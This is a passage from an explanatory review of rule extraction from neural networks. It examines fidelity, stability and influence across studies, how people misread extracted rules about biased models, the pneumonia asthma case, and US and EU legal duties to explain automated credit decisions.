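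| Dataset | Raw attributes | Groups | Baseline | Fidelity, raw | Fidelity, grouped | Overlap, raw | Overlap, grouped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flickr | 190,991 | 30 | 63.1% | 63.2% | 83.7% | 38% | 39% |
| Facebook | 5,357 | 70 | 67.6% | 75.1% | 81.7% | 12% | 19% |
| MovieLens 1M | 3,883 | 10 | 71.7% | 75.5% | 78.9% | 9% | 75% |
| Ta-Feng | 23,719 | 10 | 54.8% | 68.7% | 69.4% | 20% | 77% |
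| Airline tweets | 5,183 | 700 | 83.9% | 90.5% | 90.8% | 33% | 18% |
| 20 Newsgroups | 41,356 | 70 | 95.8% | 96.4% | 96.1% | 26% | 16% |

Grouped rules had higher fidelity on eight of the nine datasets, and the average gain across all nine was 6 percentage points. Most of that gain came from Flickr and Libimseti, a dating site, and the average over the other seven was 2.4 points. The Libimseti figures can't all be right. They include a rule set with 99.6% accuracy that reportedly matches a model with 82.7% accuracy on 93.1% of cases. At those accuracies, the two could agree on at most 83.1% of cases.

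On Flickr, the rules built from raw attributes did hardly better than a rule set with no conditions, so the attributes in them provide almost no evidence about the model. A tree five tests deep has at most 31 tests, and each raw attribute applies to very few people. A metafeature on Flickr combines about 6,400 raw attributes on average. The metafeature rules' gain in fidelity therefore depends on treating a condition on about 6,400 attributes as the same length as a condition on one.

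Raw rules were also unstable. On Facebook, the overlap was 12%, which means that two rule sets of equal size share only about a fifth of their attributes. Grouping improved stability on five of the nine datasets. All three overlaps above 65% came from datasets with ten groups, where high overlap can arise by chance. If each tree used eight of the ten groups, picked at random, the expected overlap would be 67%.

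Ramon and colleagues rebuilt the groups for each resample and treated two groups as identical if the overlap between their 20 leading attributes exceeded 0.5. At least 14 of the 20 had to match, so groups counted as the same could still differ in up to six of these attributes.

People can also define the groups by hand, which makes them easier to understand. On Facebook, rules based on 50 hand-made categories had a fidelity of 77.7%, between those of the raw and automatic versions. On MovieLens 1M, rules based on 18 hand-made categories had a fidelity of 71.5%, slightly below the baseline of a constant answer, though a reader might still find them sensible.

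A reader can trace a metafeature back to the raw input by looking up the attributes in its group. But the grouping uses the data, not the model, and tends to put correlated attributes together, so an attribute the model relies on can share a group with its proxies, as with home ownership and insurance in the small example. Removing the group's attributes from people's records, first together and then one at a time, would show which ones affect the model.

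Because the rules use shares, their output can also depend on likes outside the groups they contain. Suppose a rule requires more than 25% of a person's likes to be in the football group, and someone has three football likes out of ten. If they then like three cookery pages, the share falls to 3/13, or 23%, and the rule no longer applies, even though cookery appears in none of the rules. The earlier bound on the influence of omitted attributes therefore doesn't cover raw attributes outside the groups in the rules.

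### Several sources of data

Medical datasets often describe the same patients through several sources, such as genes and clinical records. In *REM*, Shams, Dimanov and colleagues combined rules from these two sources to predict whether a breast tumour is ER-positive, meaning it has oestrogen receptors. Using data on 1,980 patients, they trained a neural network on the activity of 1,000 genes and a separate decision tree on 13 clinical attributes, such as age and tumour grade. They extracted rules from the network with REM-D, the optimised version of DeepRED. They then added the tree's rules and predicted the class with more rules that applied to the patient.

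| Data split | Rules from genes | Rules from clinical data | Accuracy, gene rules | Accuracy, combined rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 178 | 28 | 92.7% | 92.7% |
| 2 | 103 | 30 | 94.2% | 95.2% |
| 3 | 182 | 29 | 94.9% | 95.2% |
| 4 | 14 | 29 | 89.6% | 92.2% |
| 5 | 17 | 30 | 88.9% | 91.1% |

The combined rules may be useful for prediction, but they don't describe the network. The network never receives the clinical attributes, so none of them can influence it. The clinical tree also learned from the patients' actual tumour types, not the network's outputs. One of its rules tests which hormone therapy the patient received, and doctors choose that therapy partly based on ER status.

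The combined rule set doesn't show how much each source matters, because every rule has one vote and a source's weight therefore depends on how many rules the extraction produced from it. Clinical rules improved accuracy most in the last two splits, where they outnumbered the gene rules.

Fitting the clinical rules to the network's outputs would show how well clinical attributes serve as proxies for genes. Even if the rules had high fidelity, the attributes would have no influence on the outputs, because the network doesn't take them as inputs. Studying the influence of both sources would require a network that takes both as inputs.

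The gene rules use the network's own inputs, so they need no translation, but they are unstable. In a second task, distinguishing two tissue types of breast cancer, REM-D produced between 6 and 240 rules depending on the data split. The set of 6 averaged 1.8 conditions per rule, so it contained at most 11 of the 1,004 genes. The set of 240 averaged 6.6 conditions per rule, or nearly 1,600 in total, yet its fidelity was lower (83.7%, against 89.1% for the set of 6). Shams and colleagues trained a new network for each split, so the difference could come from the networks, the extraction or both.

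Shams and colleagues also checked whether the rules made biological sense. CDH1, the gene that appears most often in the rules, is known to be less active in one of the two tissue types, and about 80% of the rules that use it to predict that type set an upper limit on its activity. This match is reassuring about the data, but the researchers had added CDH1 to the inputs because earlier work linked it to the difference between the tissue types. The match also doesn't show whether the network relies on CDH1, which they could test by changing the gene's input value.

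The researchers then looked up which biological pathways the 50 most common genes share. This adds another view, but also another step that can fail. They had chosen nearly all the inputs for a suspected link to breast cancer, so 50 genes picked at random from those inputs might also share pathways.

### Concepts that people recognise

Rules about raw pixels are hard to read, so some methods describe images by concepts such as "contains a circle". To find a concept inside a network with Feature-Guided Analysis, the user labels images by whether they show the concept, runs them through the network, and fits a decision tree that predicts the label from the activations of hidden units. The method keeps only the leaves in which every training image has the same label. A typical rule is "if unit 15 is at most 0.68 and unit 9 is at most 0.34, the concept is present".

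In *Feature-Guided Analysis of Neural Networks*, Formica, Gregis and colleagues (2025) repeated an earlier study of the method on new data, using handwritten digits and tissue images of three lymphoma types. For each concept, they chose the rule that covered the most training images. Precision here is the share of images meeting the rule's conditions that also show the concept, and recall is the share of images showing the concept that also meet the conditions.

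| Network | Average precision | Average recall | Recall for "line" (1, 4, 7) | Recall for "circle" (0, 6, 8, 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, first network | 99.6% | 60.3% | 28.7% | 30.2% |
| Digits, second network | 99.8% | 76.4% | 59.3% | 39.1% |
| Digits, third network | 99.6% | 82.3% | 89.8% | 50.3% |

Precision was about as high for the lymphoma networks, although Formica and colleagues had kept only image patches that a network classified with a score above 95%, which probably made the task easier. Average recall also varied between networks with the same design, by up to 10 points for digits and 23 for lymphoma, when they changed only which data they used for training and testing.

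Formica and colleagues consider the method promising where precision matters most. For judging influence, however, low recall is the bigger problem. The rules go from hidden units to the concept, but to show that the concept influences the output, they would have to go the other way. In the original study, the rule for "pedestrian present" in a driving network had a recall of 35%. Even if the activation pattern in that rule always led to a particular output, it would explain the network's behavior for only about a third of the images with pedestrians.

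The rules also may not detect the concept itself. In the digit experiment, every 0, 6, 8 and 9 counted as containing a circle, even if the writer had left the loop open. A hidden layer that recognises the digits would therefore pass the test without responding to circles. An analyst could check this by opening the loop of a 6 and seeing whether the unit pattern and the network's output change. If only the pattern changes, the network detects the loop, but that decision doesn't depend on it.

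Formica and colleagues tried all 375 sets of two, three or four digits to see which concepts are easiest to find. The set {0, 6} had the highest training recall, at 98.1%. The set {1, 6} reached 94.3%, ahead of {6, 9} at 87.9% and "circle" at 69.8%, which they take to suggest that the network doesn't reason as people do. But the sets differ in size, and it is harder to cover four digits with a single rule than two. Eight of the ten best sets were pairs, although pairs make up only 45 of the 375. Comparing {1, 6} with {6, 9} is fairer because both are pairs, but it shows only that {1, 6} is easier to separate from the other digits.

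### Features inside the network

Rules can also describe when a network's internal units are active. Mihelčić and colleagues look for pairs of rules, each from a different view, that apply to the same cases. In a network that predicts dementia levels, one rule gave activation ranges for three hidden units, and the other gave ranges for five cognitive tests and other clinical measures. Both rules held for 12 patients, and at least one held for 16, an overlap of 0.75. The researchers conclude that the three units are mainly involved in detecting cognitive impairment.

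Such a close match is very unlikely to be chance, but it is only a correlation. Units in a network trained to predict dementia tend to correlate with anything else that indicates dementia, including tests the network never receives. The clinical rule gives an analyst a list of measures to change, provided the network takes them as inputs.

#### Sparse features in a table-based network

A single hidden unit may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network meant to separate them. It rebuilds a layer's activations from a set of features, only some of which are active for any one input. In *XNNTAB*, Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025) put one between the last hidden layer and the output of a network for tabular data, then retrained the output layer so that each class's score became a weighted sum of the features. The rules describe this new network, which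 performs about as well as the original.

To explain a feature, they mark the training inputs that activate it strongly and search for a rule that covers as many of these as possible and no others. Four of the rules for a census dataset follow.

| Rule for strong activation | People who strongly activate the feature | People covered by the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Not married, education level below 13, capital gain at most 8,028 | 15,294 | 11,625 |
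| Female, aged 18 or under, works at most 24 hours a week | 978 | 236 |
| Capital gain above 26,532, not classed as "other relative" | 226 | 185 |
| Capital gain above 26,532, not in farming or fishing, works more than 18 hours a week | 225 | 183 |

The link from features to output is exact, but the rules linking attributes to features are approximate. The rule about young women leaves out 76% of the people who strongly activate its feature, and some of them could be men. An auditor who sees "female" in the rule therefore can't conclude that the network treats women differently. Changing the gender entry and recording both the feature and the output would show whether it does.

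The two rules about capital gains suggest how irrelevant conditions end up in rules. They have the same threshold and cover almost the same number of people, but one excludes a family role and the other an occupation. Because a rule is not allowed to cover even one wrong training example, the learner probably added these conditions to remove a few exceptions. Like the trees in DeepRED, it works only from training inputs, so its rules can also include proxies.

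A feature's absence from the rules is also weak evidence that it has no influence. The network uses every active feature, including those the search found no rule for. It also uses the strength of each activation, while the rules describe only whether it is high. On one dataset, an average of 115 features were active per decision, so even a complete set of short rules would be hard to combine by hand. Elhadri and colleagues acknowledge both limits.

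#### Attention features in a language model

In a language model, the raw inputs are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model has parts called attention heads. At each position in the text, a head combines information from that position and the earlier ones by taking a weighted average. *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) extracted rules for features in the outputs of these heads in GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model.

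They calculate two scores from the head's weights. If an input feature *k* is active at an earlier position and *q* at the current one, the scores for an output feature are

$$\text{value}(k)=d_k^\top W_V^\top u,\qquad \text{attention}(q,k)=d_q^\top W_Q^\top W_K d_k.$$

Here $d_k$ and $d_q$ are the directions that represent the input features, *u* is the direction of the output feature, and the *W*s are the head's weight matrices. The value score measures how much *k* raises or lowers the output feature. The attention score measures how strongly *q* directs attention to *k*. The researchers found three kinds of rule:

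- **Skip-gram rules.** The feature is active if one token follows another, possibly with a gap. One feature responds to "then" after an earlier "If". Both scores are positive.
- **Absence rules.** A third token suppresses the feature. One feature responds to "com" after "://", as in a web address, but not if "twitter" appears too. "Twitter" draws more attention than "://" and has a slightly negative value score.
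- **Counting rules.** The activation depends on how often something occurs. One feature tends to be more active when "games" appears several times.

Absence rules work because total attention is fixed, so attention to one token leaves less for the others. If "twitter" and "://" received equal attention and no other token received any, one "twitter" would halve the weight on "://", and four would reduce it to a fifth. People usually interpret features by reading the texts that activate them most. This would rarely reveal the influence of "twitter" because the word is missing from those texts.

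Friedman and colleagues tested first-layer features by adding suppressing tokens to the start of texts that contained the skip-gram pattern. The average activation fell, and it fell further as they added more copies. This is direct evidence that the tokens influence the features, and it doesn't depend on which tokens usually occur together.

In the first layer, each token corresponds to a known input, so the rules translate easily into words. Later layers receive features that combine several tokens, and other parts of the model process these features between layers. Tracing a rule back to tokens then requires a rule for every earlier step, and the description is incomplete if some are left out. Skip-gram rules also fit later layers less well. About 100 rules were enough to describe most features well, but the test compared only the texts with the highest activations against random texts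 in which the feature was inactive. Near misses were rare, so the test could easily fail to detect rules that apply too often.

The token experiment measured a feature's activation, not the next word the model predicts. Later layers might not use the feature, or might cancel its effect. To show that "twitter" influences the prediction through this feature, the researchers would have to add the token, then restore the feature to its original value and see whether the prediction changes back.

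### Comparing views fairly

Of these studies, the one by Ramon and colleagues comes closest to a fair comparison, because the model, the data and the maximum tree depth are the same in both views. It doesn't test whether the attributes in the rules influence the model. A comparison that does could work as follows:

1. **Use one network.** Train it once and fit all the rules to its outputs, not to the true labels.
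2. **Use the same test inputs.** Include enough of them to find cases where the rule sets disagree, and count how often each one matches the network there.
3. **Make the rules equally complex.** Limit the number of conditions, but also report how many raw attributes a reader would need to check. Repeat the comparison at several sizes, since one view may do better only when the rules are very short.
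4. **Translate the attributes back to raw inputs.** List every raw input that can change a condition, including any that enter through a total or an average. Measure stability on these lists, so that a view doesn't look stable merely because it has few attributes.
5. **Make the same changes to the raw inputs.** Run the network on the altered inputs, recalculate each view, and compare how often the outputs of the network and the rule sets change.

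The table shows the last step applied to the network that approves homeowners, where home ownership and insurance have the same value for 95% of applicants. Each change reverses one entry for every applicant.

| Description | Fidelity | Output changes when home entry is reversed | Output changes when insurance entry is reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The network itself | – | 100% | 0 |
| "If the applicant owns a home, approve" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
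| "If the applicant is insured, approve" | 95% | 0 | 100% |
| "If the applicant has both, approve" | 97.5% | 50% | 50% |

All three rule sets have a fidelity of at least 95%, but only the first responds to the changes as the network does.

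## How people read and use extracted rules

Lakkaraju and Bastani produced rules for a biased bail model. The rules left out race and gender, and the researchers tested how people with some legal knowledge react to such rules.

### Trust in a biased bail model

The 47 participants were law students. Sixteen reported in-depth knowledge of bail decisions, and the others were at least somewhat familiar with them. In a US bail hearing, a judge decides whether a defendant is likely to flee or commit another crime before trial.

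The students first looked at the 37 attributes in a dataset of about 32,000 defendants and marked which ones a model should use and which it should leave out. They all wanted to leave out race and gender. They most wanted a model to use earlier time in jail and earlier failures to appear in court. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a model that used race and gender but neither of the two preferred attributes. It was 83.3% accurate on new defendants.

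In the second stage, 41 of the students each saw either the model or one of three rule sets imitating it, assigned at random. They then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What participants saw | Contains race and gender | Contains jail and court history | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | yes | no | 100% | 9.1% |
| Rule set 1 | no | no | 97.3% | 70% |
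| Rule set 2 | yes | yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Rule set 3 | no | yes | 98.2% | 88% |

Lakkaraju and Bastani calculated that participants were 9.8 times more likely to trust the model if they saw the third rule set than if they saw the model itself. Fidelity was similar for all three rule sets and highest for the one that produced the least trust, so it doesn't explain the difference. In explaining their answers, participants wrote mainly about whether race and gender appeared. Lakkaraju and Bastani had warned all participants that the explanations showed correlations and not causes, but most who saw the first or third rule set still trusted the model.

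The figure of 9.8 is imprecise. The 41 participants were split into four groups of about ten, and 9.1% corresponds to one person in eleven. If one more person in that group had trusted the model, the ratio would have halved. The gap between 9.1% and 88% is still too large to attribute to chance, but the gap between 70% and 88% amounts to about two people. The participants were students, not judges, and they assessed a single model. That model was itself a rule set, so Lakkaraju and Bastani could show participants how it worked and test whether they would then trust it, which they couldn't have done in the same way with a neural network.

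The study also measured trust, which is not quite the same as a belief about influence, and did not ask participants which attributes they thought the model used. Their written reasons suggest that many assumed the model ignored race because the rules didn't mention it. That inference would have been unsafe even if the rules had matched the model's predictions on all the data.

The other six students used an interactive tool that could produce rules about attributes they chose, and only one of them trusted the model. Six people are too few to establish much, but the result makes sense, because someone who can ask how the model treats defendants of different races doesn't have to guess the answer from what a rule set leaves out. But the tool helps only if the reader thinks to ask about the right attribute.

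Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) reported in *Fairwashing* that rule lists can closely match a biased model while looking considerably fairer, so the risk extends beyond bail.

### When rules help readers

The law students could read the rules well enough, but the rules omitted what they needed to know. When a rule is true of the system, it can help people identify the decisive attribute. In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) asked healthy participants to imagine that they had diabetes and were getting advice on insulin doses from a computer. According to one explanation, the system advised a lower dose because the temperature was below 10 degrees, and would have advised a normal dose above 30. Participants who saw explanations like this were better at naming the attribute behind a piece of advice than those who saw none, although those without explanations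 were already right nearly 70% of the time.

In one experiment, rules didn't help participants predict a system's advice in new situations, even though participants felt they understood the system better. In a separate experiment, the system's advice was right only two thirds of the time, and people who saw rules followed it more often than people who saw no explanation, including when it was wrong. The system was fictitious and worked by fixed rules, so the explanations were true by design. A rule extracted from a network may not match what the network does, so a person can read the rule correctly and still name the wrong attribute.

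Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, used rules that imitated a real network. They trained small neural networks to judge wine quality or whether mushrooms are edible, each from six attributes. Some of their 340 participants saw a decision tree fitted to the network's outputs, others saw the weights of a linear surrogate, and a third group saw a mixture. They chose the test cases so that each surrogate matched the network 90% of the time.

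Rules helped people predict the network's output, but only while the rules were visible. With the tree on screen, accuracy was 78.7% for mushrooms and 74.8% for wine. Without it, accuracy was 63.9% for both. Following the tree perfectly would have given 90%. People seemed to remember weights better than rules, since those who had learned the wine weights were right 72.3% of the time with the explanations hidden.

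A second task tested more directly whether people could tell which attributes influence the network. Participants had to change one attribute to flip the network's output. On the wine data, people who had seen rules succeeded in 26.8% of cases, compared with 43.6% for people who had seen weights. On the mushroom data, there was no significant difference.

Despite the low success rate, participants may have picked influential attributes but changed them too little. A threshold test on the network would reveal the same error. Participants who used rules made smaller changes, probably because they aimed just past the tree's cut-off values. When Bin Rawshan and colleagues simulated how people reason about the explanations, larger changes succeeded more often. They conclude that the surrogates' boundaries differed substantially from the network's. Ordinary readers may do worse than these participants,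 because the researchers excluded another 300 people who failed a comprehension check.

In a loan experiment with 288 participants, Anchors rules did not significantly improve the accuracy of people's decisions. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, measured accuracy against the loans' true outcomes, not the model's predictions. Participants could have understood the rules perfectly and still not known when the model was wrong, so the result is weak evidence about whether the rules helped them understand the model.

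### Predicting an output without knowing the reason

People can predict a model's output without knowing what it depends on, much as rules can agree with a model's decisions while sharing few of its top attributes. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people graphs of values over time, which a simulated AI sorted into two classes. A peak or a valley somewhere in the graph determined the class. Highlighting marked where the AI had found that feature. Depending on the group, 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the highlighted area covered the right place.

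With fully correct highlighting, 23 of 51 participants predicted at least 16 of the AI's 20 classifications. Only 12 of the 23 could name the pattern, while nine described a wrong one and two found none. Baer and colleagues point out that some of these 11 may have recognised the pattern without being able to put it into words. But if the participants had been tested only on their predictions, all 23 would have appeared to understand the AI.

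Participants' average accuracy was 69.0% when all of the highlighting was correct, 54.4% when 70% of the highlighted area was correct, and 52.5% when 55% was, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The comparison between 100% and 85% correct highlighting was inconclusive. Participants judged their own understanding poorly, since 37% of those in the 55% group agreed that they understood how the AI worked. The highlighting percentages measure position rather than fidelity, so the study is not evidence that readers can safely ignore the errors in a rule set with 85% or 95% fidelity.

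#### Reading too much into what is shown

Readers can also assume that a model uses whatever attributes they see. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) gave 83 people a model that predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam. It predicted failure for Black men and success for everyone else. Participants saw each graduate's full profile, including academic attributes. One participant, a law student, sensibly objected that admission test scores, grades and school rankings can't perfectly predict who will pass, but the model used none of these. Three participants partly identified what the model used, and nobody identified it fully.

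Some participants also saw accurate but unhelpful information, such as statistics about the model's performance and the results of similar graduates. Those who saw all of it agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% in the other groups. Correll and colleagues had deliberately left out the importance scores that would have revealed that the model used race and gender. The experiment therefore shows how irrelevant detail can mislead people, but it doesn't show that explanations in general do. The whole model can be written as one short rule, "if the graduate is Black and male, predict failure", and participants would probably have recognised the problem if they had seen it. Adding redundant conditions about grades might have hidden the problem, although no group saw such a rule.

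Readers also draw conclusions that explanations don't support. In the interviews reported in *Explanation Navigator* (2026), some participants saw that an attribute's current value had counted against an applicant and concluded from this which way the value should change. Participants also assumed that a trend for one applicant would hold for others. Both inferences can be wrong when attributes interact. In the earlier loan network, having no debts matters for a steady earner who owns a home but lacks a long credit history, but it makes no difference for someone without a steady income.

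People can miss a model's bias even when an explanation shows the attribute responsible for it. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, built loan models biased against women. One used gender directly, and the other used the applicant's university, which could indicate gender because some of the universities were women's colleges. Scores showing how each attribute had affected the prediction helped participants notice the first bias but not the second. With both models, people who saw the scores approved fewer women than people who didn't.

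Participants became more aware of the second bias when the researchers told them both that the model was biased and which universities were associated with women. When they also saw the scores, their own decisions became fairer. The scores weren't rules, but a rule such as "if the applicant attended this college, refuse" would have the same limitation. Even if the rule described the network accurately and had no redundant conditions, a reader would need to know who attends the college to see whom it affects.

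### The pneumonia rule

In the mid-1990s, a medical project compared several ways of predicting the risk that a pneumonia patient would die. Neural networks were the most accurate, as Caruana (2017) recounted in a keynote talk. Another method learned readable rules from the same patient data, including "if the patient has asthma, the risk is lower". The team decided the network wasn't safe to use on patients and chose logistic regression instead.

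The rule described a real pattern in the data. Pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than other pneumonia patients because they tended to seek care sooner and because doctors, who considered them to be at very high risk, treated them aggressively and often admitted them to intensive care. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit might have sent these patients home without the treatment that had lowered their risk.

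The rule was only indirect evidence about the network. It wasn't an extracted rule in the usual sense, because the rule learner was fitted to patients' outcomes and never used the network's outputs. Caruana argued that if the rule learner had found the pattern, the network probably had too. That is plausible, since both learned from the same data and the network predicted deaths more accurately. But accurate models of the same data can rely on different attributes. The network might have made little use of the asthma entry and learned the pattern through other attributes common among people with asthma. Changing the asthma entry for a sample of patients and running the network again would have directly tested how much the entry influenced the network's predictions.

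The team's caution was reasonable even without that test. They would have needed evidence from the network itself to claim that it relied on asthma, but a serious possibility of harm was enough reason to keep it away from patients. If the network had learned the pattern, it could have given low risk ratings to people who might die without intensive care. If it hadn't, rejecting it meant settling for a less accurate model. Logistic regression could have learned the same pattern, but the team would have seen it as a weight on asthma and could have corrected it.

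A reassuring result for asthma wouldn't have shown that the network was safe either, because any illness that brings faster or more intensive treatment could produce a similar pattern. Researchers later found such patterns for chest pain and heart disease, using a more readable model that adds up a separate curve for each attribute. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the 1990s team hadn't known about these patterns because the rule learner produced no rules about either condition. The researchers believe the old network had also learned them, though this too is an inference from the data. Anyone who had fixed the asthma problem and treated the other rules as a complete list of dangers would have missed both patterns.

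### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require a US lender that refuses credit to give the applicant specific reasons or tell them that they can ask for the reasons. The lender must state the principal reasons, and saying that the applicant failed an internal standard or scored too low isn't enough. Under the regulation's official interpretation, the reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender considered or scored, but the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

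The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees these rules, said in a 2022 circular that lenders can't use a complex algorithm if doing so prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. In a footnote, the bureau added that lenders must be able to validate the accuracy of after-the-fact approximations, such as surrogates, which may not be possible for less interpretable models. The bureau withdrew dozens of guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender would need to check the circular's status before relying on it. The circular only interpreted the duty, so withdrawing it would remove the bureau's advice about approximations but leave the Act and Regulation B in place.

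Neither of them sets a minimum fidelity. A fidelity of 95% is also measured across all applicants, while the duty applies to each person the lender refuses. Suppose a network refuses 100 of 1,000 applicants, and a rule set gives a different decision for 50 of the 1,000. If the network refused all 50, the rules contain no reason for half of the refusals. The rules match every refusal if the network approved all 50. A lender would therefore need to measure fidelity among refused applicants.

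Even a rule that matches a refusal can give the wrong reason for it. In the earlier example of a network that approves homeowners, the rule "if the applicant is insured, approve; otherwise refuse" has a fidelity of 95%. A lender using it would tell most refused applicants that they were refused because they lacked home insurance. But the network ignores insurance, so an applicant who bought it and reapplied would be refused again, and the rule seems to fail the legal standard. The rule set based on home ownership would give the correct reason. A third rule set that used home ownership but had a fidelity of only 95% because of errors elsewhere could still give the correct reason for a particular refusal.

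The regulation leaves several questions open:

- It doesn't settle whether a lender has "considered" an attribute that the network receives but that never changes its output.
- It gives no general method for deciding which reasons are principal when several sets of attributes would each be enough for a refusal.
- It doesn't specify how a lender should validate a surrogate, or whether a low average error rate can excuse a wrong reason in an individual notice.

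### Explaining automated decisions in the European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic behind decisions that are made entirely by automated means and have legal or similarly significant effects. In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, the EU Court of Justice explained what this right requires. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment.

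The Court held that the customer was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their personal data to reach the result. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets the standard. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result. If a company objects that the information is a trade secret, it must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests.

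These requirements conflict in rule extraction. The exact list of 12,802 rules that NN2Rules produced for census data describes its network perfectly, but few people could understand it. A short rule set with 95% fidelity is easier to understand, but strictly speaking, it is not the procedure that the company applied. The insurance rule would almost certainly fail, because it describes a decision based on an attribute that had no effect. A short rule is harder to judge if it contains the right attributes and is true for the person concerned but leaves out how the network treats other people. It might count as a fair simplification of the procedure, but the judgment doesn't settle this, because the Court didn't rule on surrogates or set a fidelity threshold.

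The Court's suggestion about changes in a person's data offers a way around this problem, because a company can check such a statement on the network itself. Before telling a refused applicant "you would have been approved if you had owned a home", it only has to change that entry and run the network again. A change taken from a surrogate needs this check. In the wine experiment, people who had learned the surrogate's rules failed to flip the network's output in almost three quarters of their attempts.
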